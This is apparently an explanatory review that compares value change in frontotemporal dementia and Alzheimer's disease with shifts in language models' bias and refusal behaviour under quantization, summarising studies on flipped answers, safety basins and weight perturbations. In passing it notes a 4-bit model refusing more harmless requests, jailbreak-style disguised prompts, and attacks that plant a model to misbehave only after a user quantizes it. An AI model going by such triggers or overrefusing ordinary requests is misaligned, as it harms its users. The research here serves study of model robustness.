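The finding about memory is weaker than it looks. Relatives of people with Alzheimer's disease rated several kinds of memory loss in detail, and in this group the estimated effect of memory was 0.28. That was not statistically significant, but a sample of 114 is too small to rule out an effect of that size. Moral change was still the stronger predictor, at about 0.5. The same person also rated both moral change and identity, so a wife who feels that she lives with a stranger may judge her husband's honesty and kindness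 more harshly, which would inflate the link between the two.

Critics also object that "not the same person" may just mean "very different from before". Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu (2020), in *The moral self and moral duties*, tested this with a story in which a scientist swaps the brains of a loved one and a stranger. When the operation changed nothing else, 18% of participants said that neither patient was their loved one. That rose to 32% when both patients had lost their memories and 40% when both had lost their conscience. Participants were also more likely to save neither patient from death after a loss of conscience than after a loss of memory, which suggests that they meant more than dissimilarity. Under either interpretation, relatives see moral change as deeper than forgetting.

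### Lost values or a different way of applying them?

Researchers in this area have rarely asked patients for their reasons. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, interviewed seven people with mild bvFTD and seven healthy older people about seven dilemmas. Some involved harming one person to save others. Others involved making a sacrifice, such as giving up money or donating blood repeatedly to keep a stranger alive. Total scores could range from 7 to 28, with lower scores for more utilitarian answers. The two groups scored almost the same, averaging 15.1 for the patients and 15.7 for the healthy group.

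The patients mostly explained their answers by talking about kindness and helping people. They felt better about their answers than the healthy group did, making 10 of the 12 mentions of joy and only one of the six mentions of guilt. Five of the seven said they would not break rules, compared with one healthy participant. Antoniou and colleagues conclude that the patients' utilitarian answers came from positive feeling and concern for others rather than coldness.

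If they are right, some of what looks like a loss of values is a change in how patients apply them. Someone may still want to help but fail to notice what another person needs or feels. Two findings in the review by Capitani and colleagues fit this idea. People with bvFTD judge attempted harm more leniently than healthy people do, but accidental harm more harshly. The harsher judgment of accidents looks more like trouble combining what someone intended with what happened than indifference to harm, which would not explain it. In another study, 13 of 22 people with bvFTD said they would push a man to his death to save others. These 13 were worse than the other nine at working out what people feel, but the two groups did not differ in empathy or moral knowledge.

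The interviews alone cannot establish that the patients' values survived. A person who names kindness as a guiding value shows value knowledge, which bvFTD often spares. The patients also gave thin explanations even when pressed, and six of the seven changed the terms of a dilemma to escape the conflict. One proposed splitting a dose of medicine between two children, although the problem stated that a shared dose would not work. The patients talked about following rules, but they were worse than the healthy group at following the rules of the task. The study shows that prosocial reasons can remain in bvFTD, but it included only seven patients, all at a mild stage, and did not observe their daily lives, so it leaves open how much those reasons still guide conduct.

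### Patients' view of their own change

Self-descriptions are a particular problem in bvFTD because many patients don't notice that they have changed, a lack of insight called anosognosia. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 people with bvFTD and someone who knew each of them filled in the same questionnaire about changes in behaviour. The median score for increased disinhibition was 0 from the patients and 19 from the people who knew them. For apathy, the scores were 1 and 38. Patients in the study of self-awareness mentioned earlier also rated their own concern for others higher than people close to them did. This is a reason for caution about the kindness that Antoniou's patients described.

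People with Alzheimer's disease tend to have a more accurate view of their behaviour than people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). *Neural correlates of behavioural symptoms in behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia* reports that people with Alzheimer's and their carers largely agreed about what had changed, whereas people with bvFTD rated their behaviour as the same as before the illness. In *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms*, people with frontotemporal dementia had much poorer insight than those with Alzheimer's at the start of the illness, but the difference later in the illness was not statistically significant.

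In a survey of 1,246 caregivers by Kane, Dodge and colleagues (2023), in *Caregiver Experience with Frontotemporal Degeneration (FTD)*, only 36% said the person with the disease was aware or mostly aware of their symptoms. Relatives therefore have to notice the change. But they can compare the patient's behavior with last month's more easily than with that of five years ago, so they may mistake a small loss of warmth each year for stress or marital trouble.

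### Gradual or sudden decline

None of the 17 studies in the review by Capitani and colleagues can show how quickly values decline. They either compared groups of people at one point in time or described a single patient. To trace a decline, researchers would have to test the same people repeatedly.

The tissue damage is gradual but uneven. Nitrini (2008), in *Selective vulnerability of von Economo neurons in frontotemporal dementia*, points out that many brain diseases affect certain groups of cells long before their neighbours. In Alzheimer's disease, for example, one layer of the entorhinal cortex shows damage while the adjacent layers still look normal. In bvFTD, the vulnerable cells include von Economo neurons, large spindle-shaped cells found almost only in the anterior insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes. Their function is unknown,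 although their location suggests a role in social emotion.

In *von Economo neurones are selectively targeted in frontotemporal dementia*, Santillo, Nilsson and Englund (2013) counted von Economo neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex after death. For every 10,000 neighbouring neurons, people without dementia had an average of 501 von Economo neurons. The average was 352 in people with Alzheimer's disease, a difference that could have been chance, and 233 in people with behavioural variant frontotemporal dementia (bvFTD). The shortage was greatest in the brains that had shrunk least overall. This suggests that von Economo neurons die early and their neighbours die later, though the study compared different people's brains and did not follow any one brain over time.

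There are two good reasons to doubt that von Economo neurons hold a person's social values. *The pathogenesis of cingulate atrophy in behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia* notes that they make up only 1–2% of the neurons in their layer, too few to account for the severe early shrinkage of the region. Also, some people with Alzheimer's disease have early changes in behaviour much like those of bvFTD. Singleton, Pijnenburg and colleagues (2022), in *The behavioral variant of Alzheimer’s disease does not show a selective loss*, examined nine such patients and found no significant shortage of von Economo neurons compared with healthy people. Nine brains are too few to rule out a modest loss, but behaviour can probably change without a severe loss of these cells.

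Even if brain cells are lost steadily, the change in a person's values could look sudden to others, just as a model's choices can change suddenly while its decision margins shrink steadily. A man whose concern for other people's property weakens slightly every year may go on paying in shops for a long time, and his family may date the change to his first theft. The relatives in Strohminger and Nichols's study had first noticed symptoms an average of eight years earlier, so their recollections are a poor guide to how the change began.

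Police records don't depend on anyone's memory. Schroeter and colleagues describe Finnish research on about 90,000 people with dementia, which found that those with frontotemporal dementia or Alzheimer's disease committed more offences than the general population in the four years before diagnosis. After diagnosis, offending fell by up to half, and in most groups it dropped below the general rate. Since these diseases get worse over time, the fall is unlikely to mean that patients recovered their values. A person who no longer drives or goes out alone has fewer chances to break the law, and someone with advanced dementia may be unable to carry out a theft.

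## Do a model's values fade or break as its weights are stored less precisely?

Researchers store copies of the same language model at 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits per weight, ask every copy the same questions and see which answers change. Nobody can compare different amounts of brain damage in one patient this way. In the tests so far, few answers change at 8 bits and noticeably more change at 4. The damage can increase sharply at 3 bits, and at 2 bits common methods leave a model that can hardly produce a sentence.

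### How rounding changes a network

Developers usually release models with 16 bits per weight. To quantize a model, software splits the weights into groups, often of 64 or 128, and gives each group a scale, which is the distance between adjacent allowed values. It divides each weight by its group's scale and rounds the result to a whole number. It stores only the whole numbers and the scale, and multiplies them to get approximate weights when the model runs. Four bits can represent 16 whole numbers, here −8 to 7.

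Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, uses the simplest method, called round-to-nearest. For *b* bits, the calculation is:

scale = largest absolute weight in the group / (2^(*b* − 1) − 1)

stored number = weight / scale, rounded to the nearest whole number

Take a group of just four weights. The largest is 0.70, so at 4 bits the scale is 0.70 / 7 = 0.10.

| Original weight | Divided by the scale | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Error |
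|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| −0.33 | −3.3 | −3 | −0.30 | +0.03 |
| 0.12 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.04 |

If the network multiplies these weights by inputs of 1, 2, −1 and 3 and adds up the results, the original weights give 0.04 and the rounded ones give 0. Across billions of weights, many such errors cancel, but the rest carry into the next layer, which adds its own.

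Rounding moves a weight in this group by at most half the scale, which is about 0.003 at 8 bits, 0.05 at 4 bits, 0.12 at 3 bits and 0.35 at 2 bits. At 2 bits, the three smaller weights all become zero. An unusually large weight increases the possible rounding error for every weight in its group. If the 0.70 were 2.80, the scale at 4 bits would be 0.40, and the two smallest weights would become zero. Small groups limit this problem because fewer weights share a scale with the large one.

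More careful methods are designed to put the rounding errors where they do the least harm. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that are multiplied by large inputs, then rescales those weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds one weight at a time and adjusts the weights not yet rounded to make up for the error. GGUF is a file format, not a rounding method. Its 4-bit files usually store weights that were rounded in small blocks, with some sensitive parts of the network kept at higher precision.

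Different quantization methods tend to worsen a model's predictions on the same text. In *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse four models predicted 10,000 web documents after different kinds of 3-bit and 4-bit quantization. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had an average correlation of 0.82, so documents with large errors under one method usually had large errors under another. Which documents are most affected seems to depend mostly on the original network.

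### New stereotypes at lower precision

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, tested one trained disposition at five levels of numerical precision, that of answering "unknown" when there is no basis for a judgement about someone. They used 12,148 questions about age, gender, race, religion and social class from a standard test of bias. Each question describes people from different groups but gives too little information to choose between them. One might mention an older and a younger person and ask who is bad with computers. The correct answer is always "unknown", and one of the two wrong answers fits a stereotype.

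Rath and Maliakkal tested Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini, each at 16, 8, 6, 4 and 3 bits. Every version answered every question five times, with a little randomness, for a total of 911,100 answers. They then took the questions on which the 16-bit model had never given the stereotyped answer and counted how many got that answer at least once after quantization. They also measured perplexity.

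| Model | Measure | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | Newly biased questions | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% |
| | Change in perplexity | −0.2% | +1.5% | +10.5% | +83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | Newly biased questions | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% |
| | Change in perplexity | +0.1% | +0.4% | +2.8% | +10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Newly biased questions | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% |
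| | Change in perplexity | +0.1% | +0.4% | +4.0% | +27.5% |

In Rath and Maliakkal's results, only Mistral's perplexity rose by less than 3% at 4 bits, and Phi's rose by 10.5%, although their abstract puts the rise below 3% for all three models. Perplexity therefore gave some warning about Phi, but it was a poor way to compare models. At 3 bits, Mistral had by far the smallest rise in perplexity, but its share of newly biased questions was almost three times as high as Qwen's.

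The smallest percentages in the table may be partly noise. One stereotyped answer in five was enough to count a question as newly biased, and a 16-bit model could have avoided that answer by chance. Running the 16-bit models again with new random seeds would show how often this happens.

With Phi's weights stored at 3 bits, stereotyped answers made up an average of 19.5% of its answers to the 10,393 questions on which it had originally shown no bias. All of the stereotyped answers came from the 2,188 questions on which it had become biased, so it must have chosen the stereotype more than nine times out of ten on a typical one. Most of its answers to those questions had changed completely, which luck cannot explain.

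Rath and Maliakkal tried only one simple rounding scheme, and they did not report how many answers at each precision were unreadable. If the 3-bit models often failed to name an option, the percentages leave out part of the damage.

### How steady damage produces sudden flips

Going from 4 to 3 bits more than doubles the scale, which makes the errors in the weights much larger. This can sharply increase the number of changed answers, producing the apparent break in Phi's row, even if nothing inside the network has suddenly failed.

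Suppose a model's score for "unknown" is ahead of its score for the stereotyped answer by a margin *m*. Rounding changes both scores. Assume that the change in the gap between them follows a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation, or spread, of *s*. The answer flips when the gap shrinks by more than *m*, and the chance of that is:

chance of a flip = Φ(−*m*/*s*)

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

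| Margin *m* | Chance of a flip when *s* = 0.5 | Chance of a flip when *s* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 42% |
| 1 | 2.3% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 2.3% |

Doubling the spread makes little difference to an answer that was already close to a toss-up. For an answer with a margin of 2, doubling the spread from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the chance of a flip by about 700. On a test of 1,000 questions with this margin, we would expect no flips at a spread of 0.5, 23 at 1 and 159 at 2.

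This simple model comes close to predicting Phi's jump. A flip rate of 3.4% at 4 bits corresponds to a margin 1.83 times the spread. At 3 bits the scale is 7/3 times as large. If the spread grows in proportion, the margin is only 0.78 times the spread, and the formula predicts that 22% of answers will flip, compared with the 21.1% observed.

The close match is partly luck. The same calculation predicts 25% for Mistral and 19% for Qwen, both well above the observed rates. It also predicts almost no flips at 6 bits, where Phi already had 1.3%. Real questions have a wide range of margins, and those with narrow margins flip after only a small loss of precision. Still, the calculation shows that a jump in the number of biased answers is not enough evidence that values break at a critical precision.

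*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence that margins matter. It quantized ten models in five ways each and compared their answers with the originals' on 13 tests of social bias. Quantization changed 10–20% of answers where the original model had been very unsure which option to choose and, on most tests, fewer than 2% where it had been confident. On one test the models were almost certain that the right answer was "can't tell", and under 1% of those answers changed.

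Hua and colleagues also trained a model to be less certain before quantizing it, and more of its answers then flipped. This suggests that uncertainty helps cause the flips, although the extra training may have changed other things too. A tester who wants to find damage early should therefore include hard cases, where the original model only just gives the right answer. The patients with vmPFC damage likewise gave unusual answers only to the harder dilemmas.

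### Old habits or general disruption?

Rath and Maliakkal believe that quantization returns a model to habits it picked up in pretraining. On their account, the model learned stereotypes in pretraining and learned to answer "unknown" in post-training, and rounding the weights damages what it learned in post-training first.

Rounding weights to fewer levels, called quantization, could plausibly make a model's values fade or break, because post-training may change most weights only slightly. If post-training moved a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the allowed levels are 0.10 apart, both numbers round to 0.30 and the change disappears. Rounding would also exaggerate a few changes, since 0.34 and 0.36 become 0.30 and 0.40. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, mention earlier work in which quantization brought back knowledge that researchers had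 trained a model to forget.

A model may also keep the habits it had before post-training, and could return to them. Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training. The patterns pretraining had formed around party politics were still in the network afterwards, but they no longer drove its answers. Tam suggests that such a model may be more fragile than its neutral answers imply, but did not test this by quantizing it.

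Rath and Maliakkal's results fit general disruption at least as well as a return to old habits. On questions that the 16-bit models had almost always answered with the stereotype, stereotyped answers fell from 95.8% to 70.6% at 3 bits. A return to old habits should have left those answers unchanged.

The totals are consistent with this. "Unknown" fell from 76.4% of answers at 16 bits to 63.1% at 3 bits, while stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% to 24.2%. The remaining answers, which picked the person who did not fit the stereotype, therefore rose from 6.1% to 12.7%. The two kinds of wrong answer rose by almost the same amount, 6.7 and 6.6 percentage points, which is what one would expect if the damaged models had often guessed between the two people.

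These are net changes, so the flips on individual questions could be less evenly divided. Mistral is a partial exception, because at 3 bits it chose the stereotype more than a third of the time, which is more often than guessing among three options would produce. General disruption probably explains most of the change, perhaps with some pull towards stereotypes in Mistral. A comparison with random changes of the same size would help separate the two explanations.

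Other studies have not found a consistent direction either. Hua and colleagues, who tested models at no lower than 4 bits, found that overall bias scores were about as likely to rise as to fall. On one test, 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased without a significant change in the overall score. The true figure may be lower, because the automatic classifier that judged those answers overcounts changes on some tests. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, report slightly more stereotyping and unfairness in text written by quantized models, especially after strong compression, but sometimes less toxic language.

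An overall score can also hide opposite changes for different groups of people. In the quantized versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, Hua and colleagues found that biased answers fell by 10.3% on questions about short people and rose by 7% on questions about men.

### When the network itself stops working

The margin calculation assumes that the network still works and is merely less precise. Zhou and colleagues looked for the point where that assumption fails. They tested four models on simple facts, such as a country's capital, and compared the original networks with copies compressed with GPTQ to 4 and 2 bits.

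At 4 bits the models lost some facts, but the correct answer usually stayed among their top few candidates. Zhou and colleagues call this signal degradation, because the network still processes information in the same way but with more noise. When they copied internal activity from the original model into the early layers of the 4-bit one, the correct answer became much more likely again. They also recovered between 64% and 81% of the lost facts, depending on the model, without retraining, by keeping a few sensitive parts of the network at 8 bits and amplifying the output of the most confident layer.

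At 2 bits, accuracy fell to zero. The correct answer dropped thousands of places in the models' ranking of candidates, and the models mostly produced common words such as "the". Zhou and colleagues call this "computation collapse". In Llama 3.1 8B, storing only the first two layers at 2 bits, with the other 30 left untouched, cut accuracy from 100% to 42% on facts that the 4-bit model still recalled correctly. None of the repairs worked, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that only retraining could help.

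If values behave like facts, which is not certain, a 4-bit model that gives a bad answer to a moral question may still contain a weakened version of the good one, and a developer might be able to restore it with little effort. A collapsed model, by contrast, has no values left to measure. It will also fail to help with harmful requests because it cannot write a useful answer, and a careless evaluator could record that as a refusal.

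Duan studied the gradual part of this decline inside the network using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal activity into thousands of patterns called features. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or idea. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity across a large sample of text had a correlation above 0.9 with its activity in the original model. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, 99% of features survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7, 51% at 6, 28% at 5 and 12% at 4.

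Most features became blurred before they were lost. At 6 bits, almost half had fallen below 0.9 but none below 0.5. By 4 bits, 55% had fallen below 0.5. Perplexity did not reflect the early losses. At 7 bits it improved by almost 6%, even though 19% of features no longer met the standard for survival. The features with the strongest peaks of activity lasted longest, much as answers with wide margins outlast those with narrow ones. At 6 bits, 92% of the strongest quarter survived, compared with 5% of the weakest.

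Duan's figures are probably worse than those for a typical downloadable 4-bit model. The study used plain round-to-nearest quantization with one scale per row of weights, and it tested only two small models. It did not look for features connected with honesty or harm, so nobody knows whether those are stronger or weaker than average. A model can often give the same answer even when many of its features have degraded.

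### Political positions at 8 and 4 bits

Tests of stereotypes and facts cover a small part of what a model might value. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring values in the broad sense. They gave eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models the Political Compass Test, in which respondents rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements. The answers are converted into two scores between −10 and 10, one from economic left to right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian.

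A model's answers to such a test can depend heavily on how someone asks the questions. Debevc and colleagues therefore tested each model with 300 combinations of language, wording, answer order and other details, and repeated all of them at 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight. The larger models leaned left and libertarian.

Quantization had the smallest effect of all the factors they varied. They calculated the share of answers that pointed in the expected political direction and the share that were strong rather than mild. Neither share changed by more than 0.05 between precisions, while changing the language often moved a model's position on the compass by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The broad political leaning of these models therefore survives 4-bit storage largely intact.

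That is good evidence against a general collapse of values at 4 bits, but both shares are averages, which can hide flips on individual statements. The test also records stated opinions rather than conduct, and nobody ran it at 3 bits, where Phi and Mistral deteriorated most. The smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, had no consistent leaning at any point for quantization to damage. Its answers pointed in the expected direction exactly half the time, the same as chance.

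Nor does a stable political average guarantee that narrower behaviour is safe, as the drop in refusals in Kadadekar's compressed Llama model shows.

### Whether larger models hold up better

For ordinary text prediction, larger models do lose less. Ouyang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, quantized more than 1,500 snapshots of models taken at different stages of training. They measured how much each one's loss rose, where loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and fitted this formula:

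added loss = 0.017 × *D*^0.525 / (*N*^0.226 × *P*^5.50)

*N* is the number of parameters (roughly the number of weights), *D* is the number of tokens in the training text, and *P* is the number of bits per weight. According to the formula, having ten times as many parameters reduces the added loss by about 40%, using ten times as much training text more than triples it, and going from 4 bits to 3 multiplies it by almost five. A model would need roughly a thousand times as many parameters to make up for that lost bit.

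Ouyang and colleagues suggest that training makes smaller adjustments to the weights as it goes on, often in the third or fourth decimal place, and that rounding erases them. If so, the most fragile models are small ones trained on a great deal of text, which are also the ones people are most likely to compress to fit on a phone.

A model's size is a much weaker guide to whether trained behaviour survives. Hua and colleagues compared Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found no consistent advantage for the larger ones. Models of about the same size differed more from one another. Quantization significantly changed 2% of the bias scores for Qwen 2 7B, but 7% for Llama 3.1 8B and 9% for Ministral 8B. Of the three models Rath and Maliakkal tested, Phi was the smallest and did worst at 3 bits, but Mistral and Qwen had very different results despite being about the same size.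 Debevc and colleagues did find that quantization affected larger models less, though the effects were small overall.

The margin calculation may explain how these findings can all be true. A larger network may average out more of the rounding errors, which reduces the spread *s*. But the chance of a flip also depends on the margin *m*, which depends on how firmly training established the behaviour. A large model with narrow margins could therefore lose more of what it learned than a small model with wide ones.

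## Does the size of the damage decide which way behaviour moves?

Larger rounding errors change more of a model's answers, but that doesn't show which way the answers change. Kadadekar's compressed Llama model refused far fewer harmful requests than the original, while other audits have found compressed models that refuse more.

One explanation for why audits disagree is that they tested different models. Any disturbance of a given size would push a particular model the same way, but some models would lean towards refusing and others towards complying. Alternatively, the direction may depend on which weights the errors raise and which they lower. Two copies of one model, stored at the same precision, could then move in opposite directions.

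In *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, Kaya (2026) compared three small chat models (Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B) with their compressed copies on the same prompts to tell these explanations apart.

### Two shifts in opposite directions

Kaya tested the model in two settings. In the forced start, the model had to continue a compliant reply whose opening was already written. In the free start, it received requests disguised to get past its refusals and wrote the whole reply itself. Another language model then judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

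The 8-bit copies came first, as a baseline, and predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals. Even so, in the forced start at most 35% of their replies matched the original's word for word, and the judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts. These changes nearly cancelled out, and no model's compliance rate moved by more than 1.2 percentage points, which is within the range of chance. Many of the replies whose verdicts changed were close to the boundary between complying and refusing, so one different word near the start could send the rest either way. A tester who counted only changed verdicts would have blamed 8-bit storage for damage, even though the changes had no overall direction.

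At 4 bits, two of the six results were clear shifts: Qwen2.5-3B's in the forced start and Llama's in the free start.

| Change in compliance at 4 bits, in percentage points | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | +6.2 | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −2.3 | −10.3 | +3.8 |

Llama complied with 45.0% of the 400 disguised requests at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. The verdict changed on 67 requests. Only the original complied with 54 of these, and only the 4-bit version complied with the other 13. If changes in either direction had been equally likely, the two counts would typically have differed by about 8, but they differed by 41.

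The automatic judge missed many harmful replies, so Kaya, working alone, also labelled 400 pairs from the forced start by hand, without knowing which copy had written which reply. By those labels, Qwen2.5-3B's shift was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33, so the direction is much better established than the size. Nobody labelled the free-start replies by hand, but Llama's compliance also dropped when scored by a second automatic judge, by 7.2 points.

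### The same amount of error in other patterns

To find out what determined the direction, Kaya took the real 4-bit rounding error, altered it in several ways and added each altered version to the original weights. The earlier four-weight example had rounding errors of 0, +0.03, −0.02 and −0.04. The table shows how each alteration would change them, with invented numbers for the random noise.

| Copy | What happens to the error | Errors in the example |
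|---|---|---|
| Real | Nothing | 0, +0.03, −0.02, −0.04 |
| Mirrored | Every sign reverses | 0, −0.03, +0.02, +0.04 |
| Shuffled | The same errors land on different weights in the group | −0.04, 0, +0.03, −0.02 |
| Random noise | Random numbers of the same overall size replace the errors | +0.012, −0.041, +0.025, −0.021 |
| Halved | Every error shrinks by half | 0, +0.015, −0.01, −0.02 |
| Doubled | Every error doubles | 0, +0.06, −0.04, −0.08 |

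Overall size here means the square root of the sum of the squared errors. The mirrored, shuffled and random copies all have errors of exactly the same overall size as real rounding. The mirrored copy tests whether the sign of the errors matters, and the shuffled copies test whether it matters which weight gets which error. The random copies keep only the overall size of the rounding error. If any disturbance moves a model's behaviour in the same direction, all these copies should move it the way real rounding did.

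Kaya ran the controls on the two models that had shifted, each in the setting where it had shifted, using three shuffled and three random copies of each model.

| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Mirrored | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
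| Halved | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Doubled | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random copies moved the models in both directions, with average shifts of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama, neither distinguishable from zero. The mirrored copies moved the models in the opposite direction from real rounding. Neither reversal is statistically significant by itself, but each mirrored copy differs clearly from the real one. This is good evidence against a fixed tendency to move one way as the main cause.

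A weaker lean could still account for part of Llama's shift. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results gives the part that reverses with the sign of the error, and half their sum gives the part that doesn't:

reversing part = (−10.3 − 3.7) / 2 = −7.0

fixed part = (−10.3 + 3.7) / 2 = −3.3

So up to a third of the shift may be a general tendency to comply less when the weights are disturbed. Llama's shuffled copies also averaged about half the real shift. The difference might arise because shuffling, unlike random noise, keeps the average error in each group of weights, but three copies of each kind are too few to tell.

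Six random draws also can't show that rounding error is special. One noise copy raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points, which is itself a significant change. Rounding error may be just one of many patterns, each with its own effect.

Different quantization methods vary similarly. AWQ uses the same number of bits as Kaya's default 4-bit copies, and it reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift (+4.8) but not Llama's (+1.0). Q4_K_M, a common 4-bit GGUF format, shifted neither model significantly. MXFP4, another 4-bit format, worsened Qwen2.5-3B's text prediction more than the default did but left its forced-start compliance almost unchanged. It cut Llama's free-start compliance by 16 points.

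### What size does decide

The halved and doubled copies show that the size of the damage mainly affects how far a model's behaviour moves. Across the mirrored, halved, real and doubled copies, compliance changed almost linearly with the error. Each full unit of the real error raised compliance by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and lowered it by 7.2 points for Llama.

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, give a likely reason. When changes to the weights are small, the scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens change almost in proportion:

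new scores ≈ old scores + *J* × error

*J* is a table of how strongly each score depends on each weight. In this linear approximation, doubling the error doubles the change in the scores, and reversing its sign reverses the change. Dufour and colleagues added random noise to a 7-billion-parameter model and checked how many of the changes in its top-scoring token the approximation reproduced. It reproduced 97.5% of them at the lowest noise level but only 25.3% at a level 24 times higher, so the relationship doesn't stay linear as the error grows.

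The halved error cut Llama's compliance by 5.8 points but raised perplexity on the original model's own harmless replies by only about 0.5%, an increase that a routine check would probably miss. No real format produces exactly this error, though.

### Why Llama did not become safer

4-bit Llama gave fewer harmful answers, but that may not mean it became safer, because it also refused more harmless requests written in the same disguised style. It refused 15.2% of them, compared with 9.5% at full precision. Its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed.

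A rough calculation suggests that Llama was no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose each request has a score for how harmful it looks, the scores of harmful and harmless requests form two bell curves of equal width, and the model refuses everything above a cut-off. The distance between the curves measures how well the model separates the two kinds:

distance = Φ⁻¹(share of harmful requests refused) − Φ⁻¹(share of harmless requests refused)

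Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. If every failure to comply counts as a refusal, the distance is 1.44 standard deviations for the original (55.0% and 9.5%) and 1.42 for the 4-bit copy (65.2% and 15.2%). The cut-off moved with almost no change in the separation. Kaya had not planned the comparison on harmless requests in advance, and it covered only 210 of them, so the increase in refusals of harmless requests needs confirming.

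The other models' refusal rates changed differently. 4-bit Qwen3-4B's refusal rate on the disguised harmless requests fell by 8.6 points, and 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B refused somewhat fewer of the plain ones.

### The safety basin

Earlier work had suggested that small disturbances hardly matter. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, shifted all the weights of four chat models in a random direction, in increasing steps, and then in the opposite direction. At each step they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered. The models stayed as safe as before within a region around the trained weights, which they called a "safety basin". Outside it, safety dropped abruptly, while scores on tests of knowledge changed more gradually. A 13-billion-parameter model had a wider basin than a 7-billion-parameter one.

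In Kaya's work, 4-bit rounding errors were about 9% of the size of the weights. Peng and colleagues describe harmful answers at 25%, so 4-bit rounding may well fall inside the basin. The shifts Kaya found are still compatible with this, for two reasons.

The first is the choice of prompts. Peng and colleagues mostly used blunt requests that these models refuse almost every time, and a small disturbance rarely overturns an answer with such a wide decision margin. Compliance with blunt requests also barely changed in Kaya's 4-bit Llama, going from 6.4% to 4.4%. When Peng and colleagues tried jailbreak prompts, the results were very sensitive to small changes in the weights, and some disturbed copies resisted prompts that had worked on the original.

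Second, a region can count as flat even if behaviour changes within it. *AsFT* (2025) defines the basin as the region where a harm score stays below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 10%, a copy could go from 1% harmful answers to 8% and still be inside the basin.

Direction also mattered in the basin study. In one example, Peng and colleagues shifted Llama 2's weights by the same amount in two opposite directions and asked each version for help with computer viruses. One version refused, while the other began to comply in fluent English.

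### Stable on average, different one by one

Llama's six shuffled and random copies moved by an average of 3.7 points, ignoring the direction of the change. The signed average is only −1.1 points because increases and decreases partly cancel, and it could make the model seem stable. Someone who downloads a compressed model gets a single copy, so the signed average is a poor guide to how far that copy has moved.

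Flips within one copy don't cancel as they did at 8 bits, possibly because a single error affects many prompts in the same way. The margin calculation assumes that the error affects each prompt independently, in which case the flips would cancel. But Kaya cites earlier work in which refusal depended largely on one pattern of activity inside the network. An error that slightly strengthens or weakens this pattern could push many replies towards or away from refusal at once.

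Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, found an extreme version of the same contrast. At one noise level, they concluded with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions left Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of blunt harmful requests intact. But even a small step in the most damaging direction they could find ruined every ability they tested. An attacker can search for such a direction, which ordinary rounding does not do. Kaya cites attacks in which someone prepares a model that behaves well until a user quantizes it.

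Abilities also vary from copy to copy. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made 500 slightly disturbed copies of language models and tested them on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry. The copies that improved most on one task tended to get worse at others. They think that many of the weight settings close to a large model's own produce specialists like these. Dufour and colleagues doubt that explanation, because they got similar gains without changing the weights, by adding fixed random numbers to each copy's output scores and then selecting and combining copies. Under either explanation, disturbances of equal size produce copies with different strengths.

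Picking the copy with the best test score does not reliably avoid this. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models, keeping the 20 best of 300 disturbed copies on a mathematics test. On new questions, only about a fifth of those 20, on average, still beat the original.

### When every disturbance does harm

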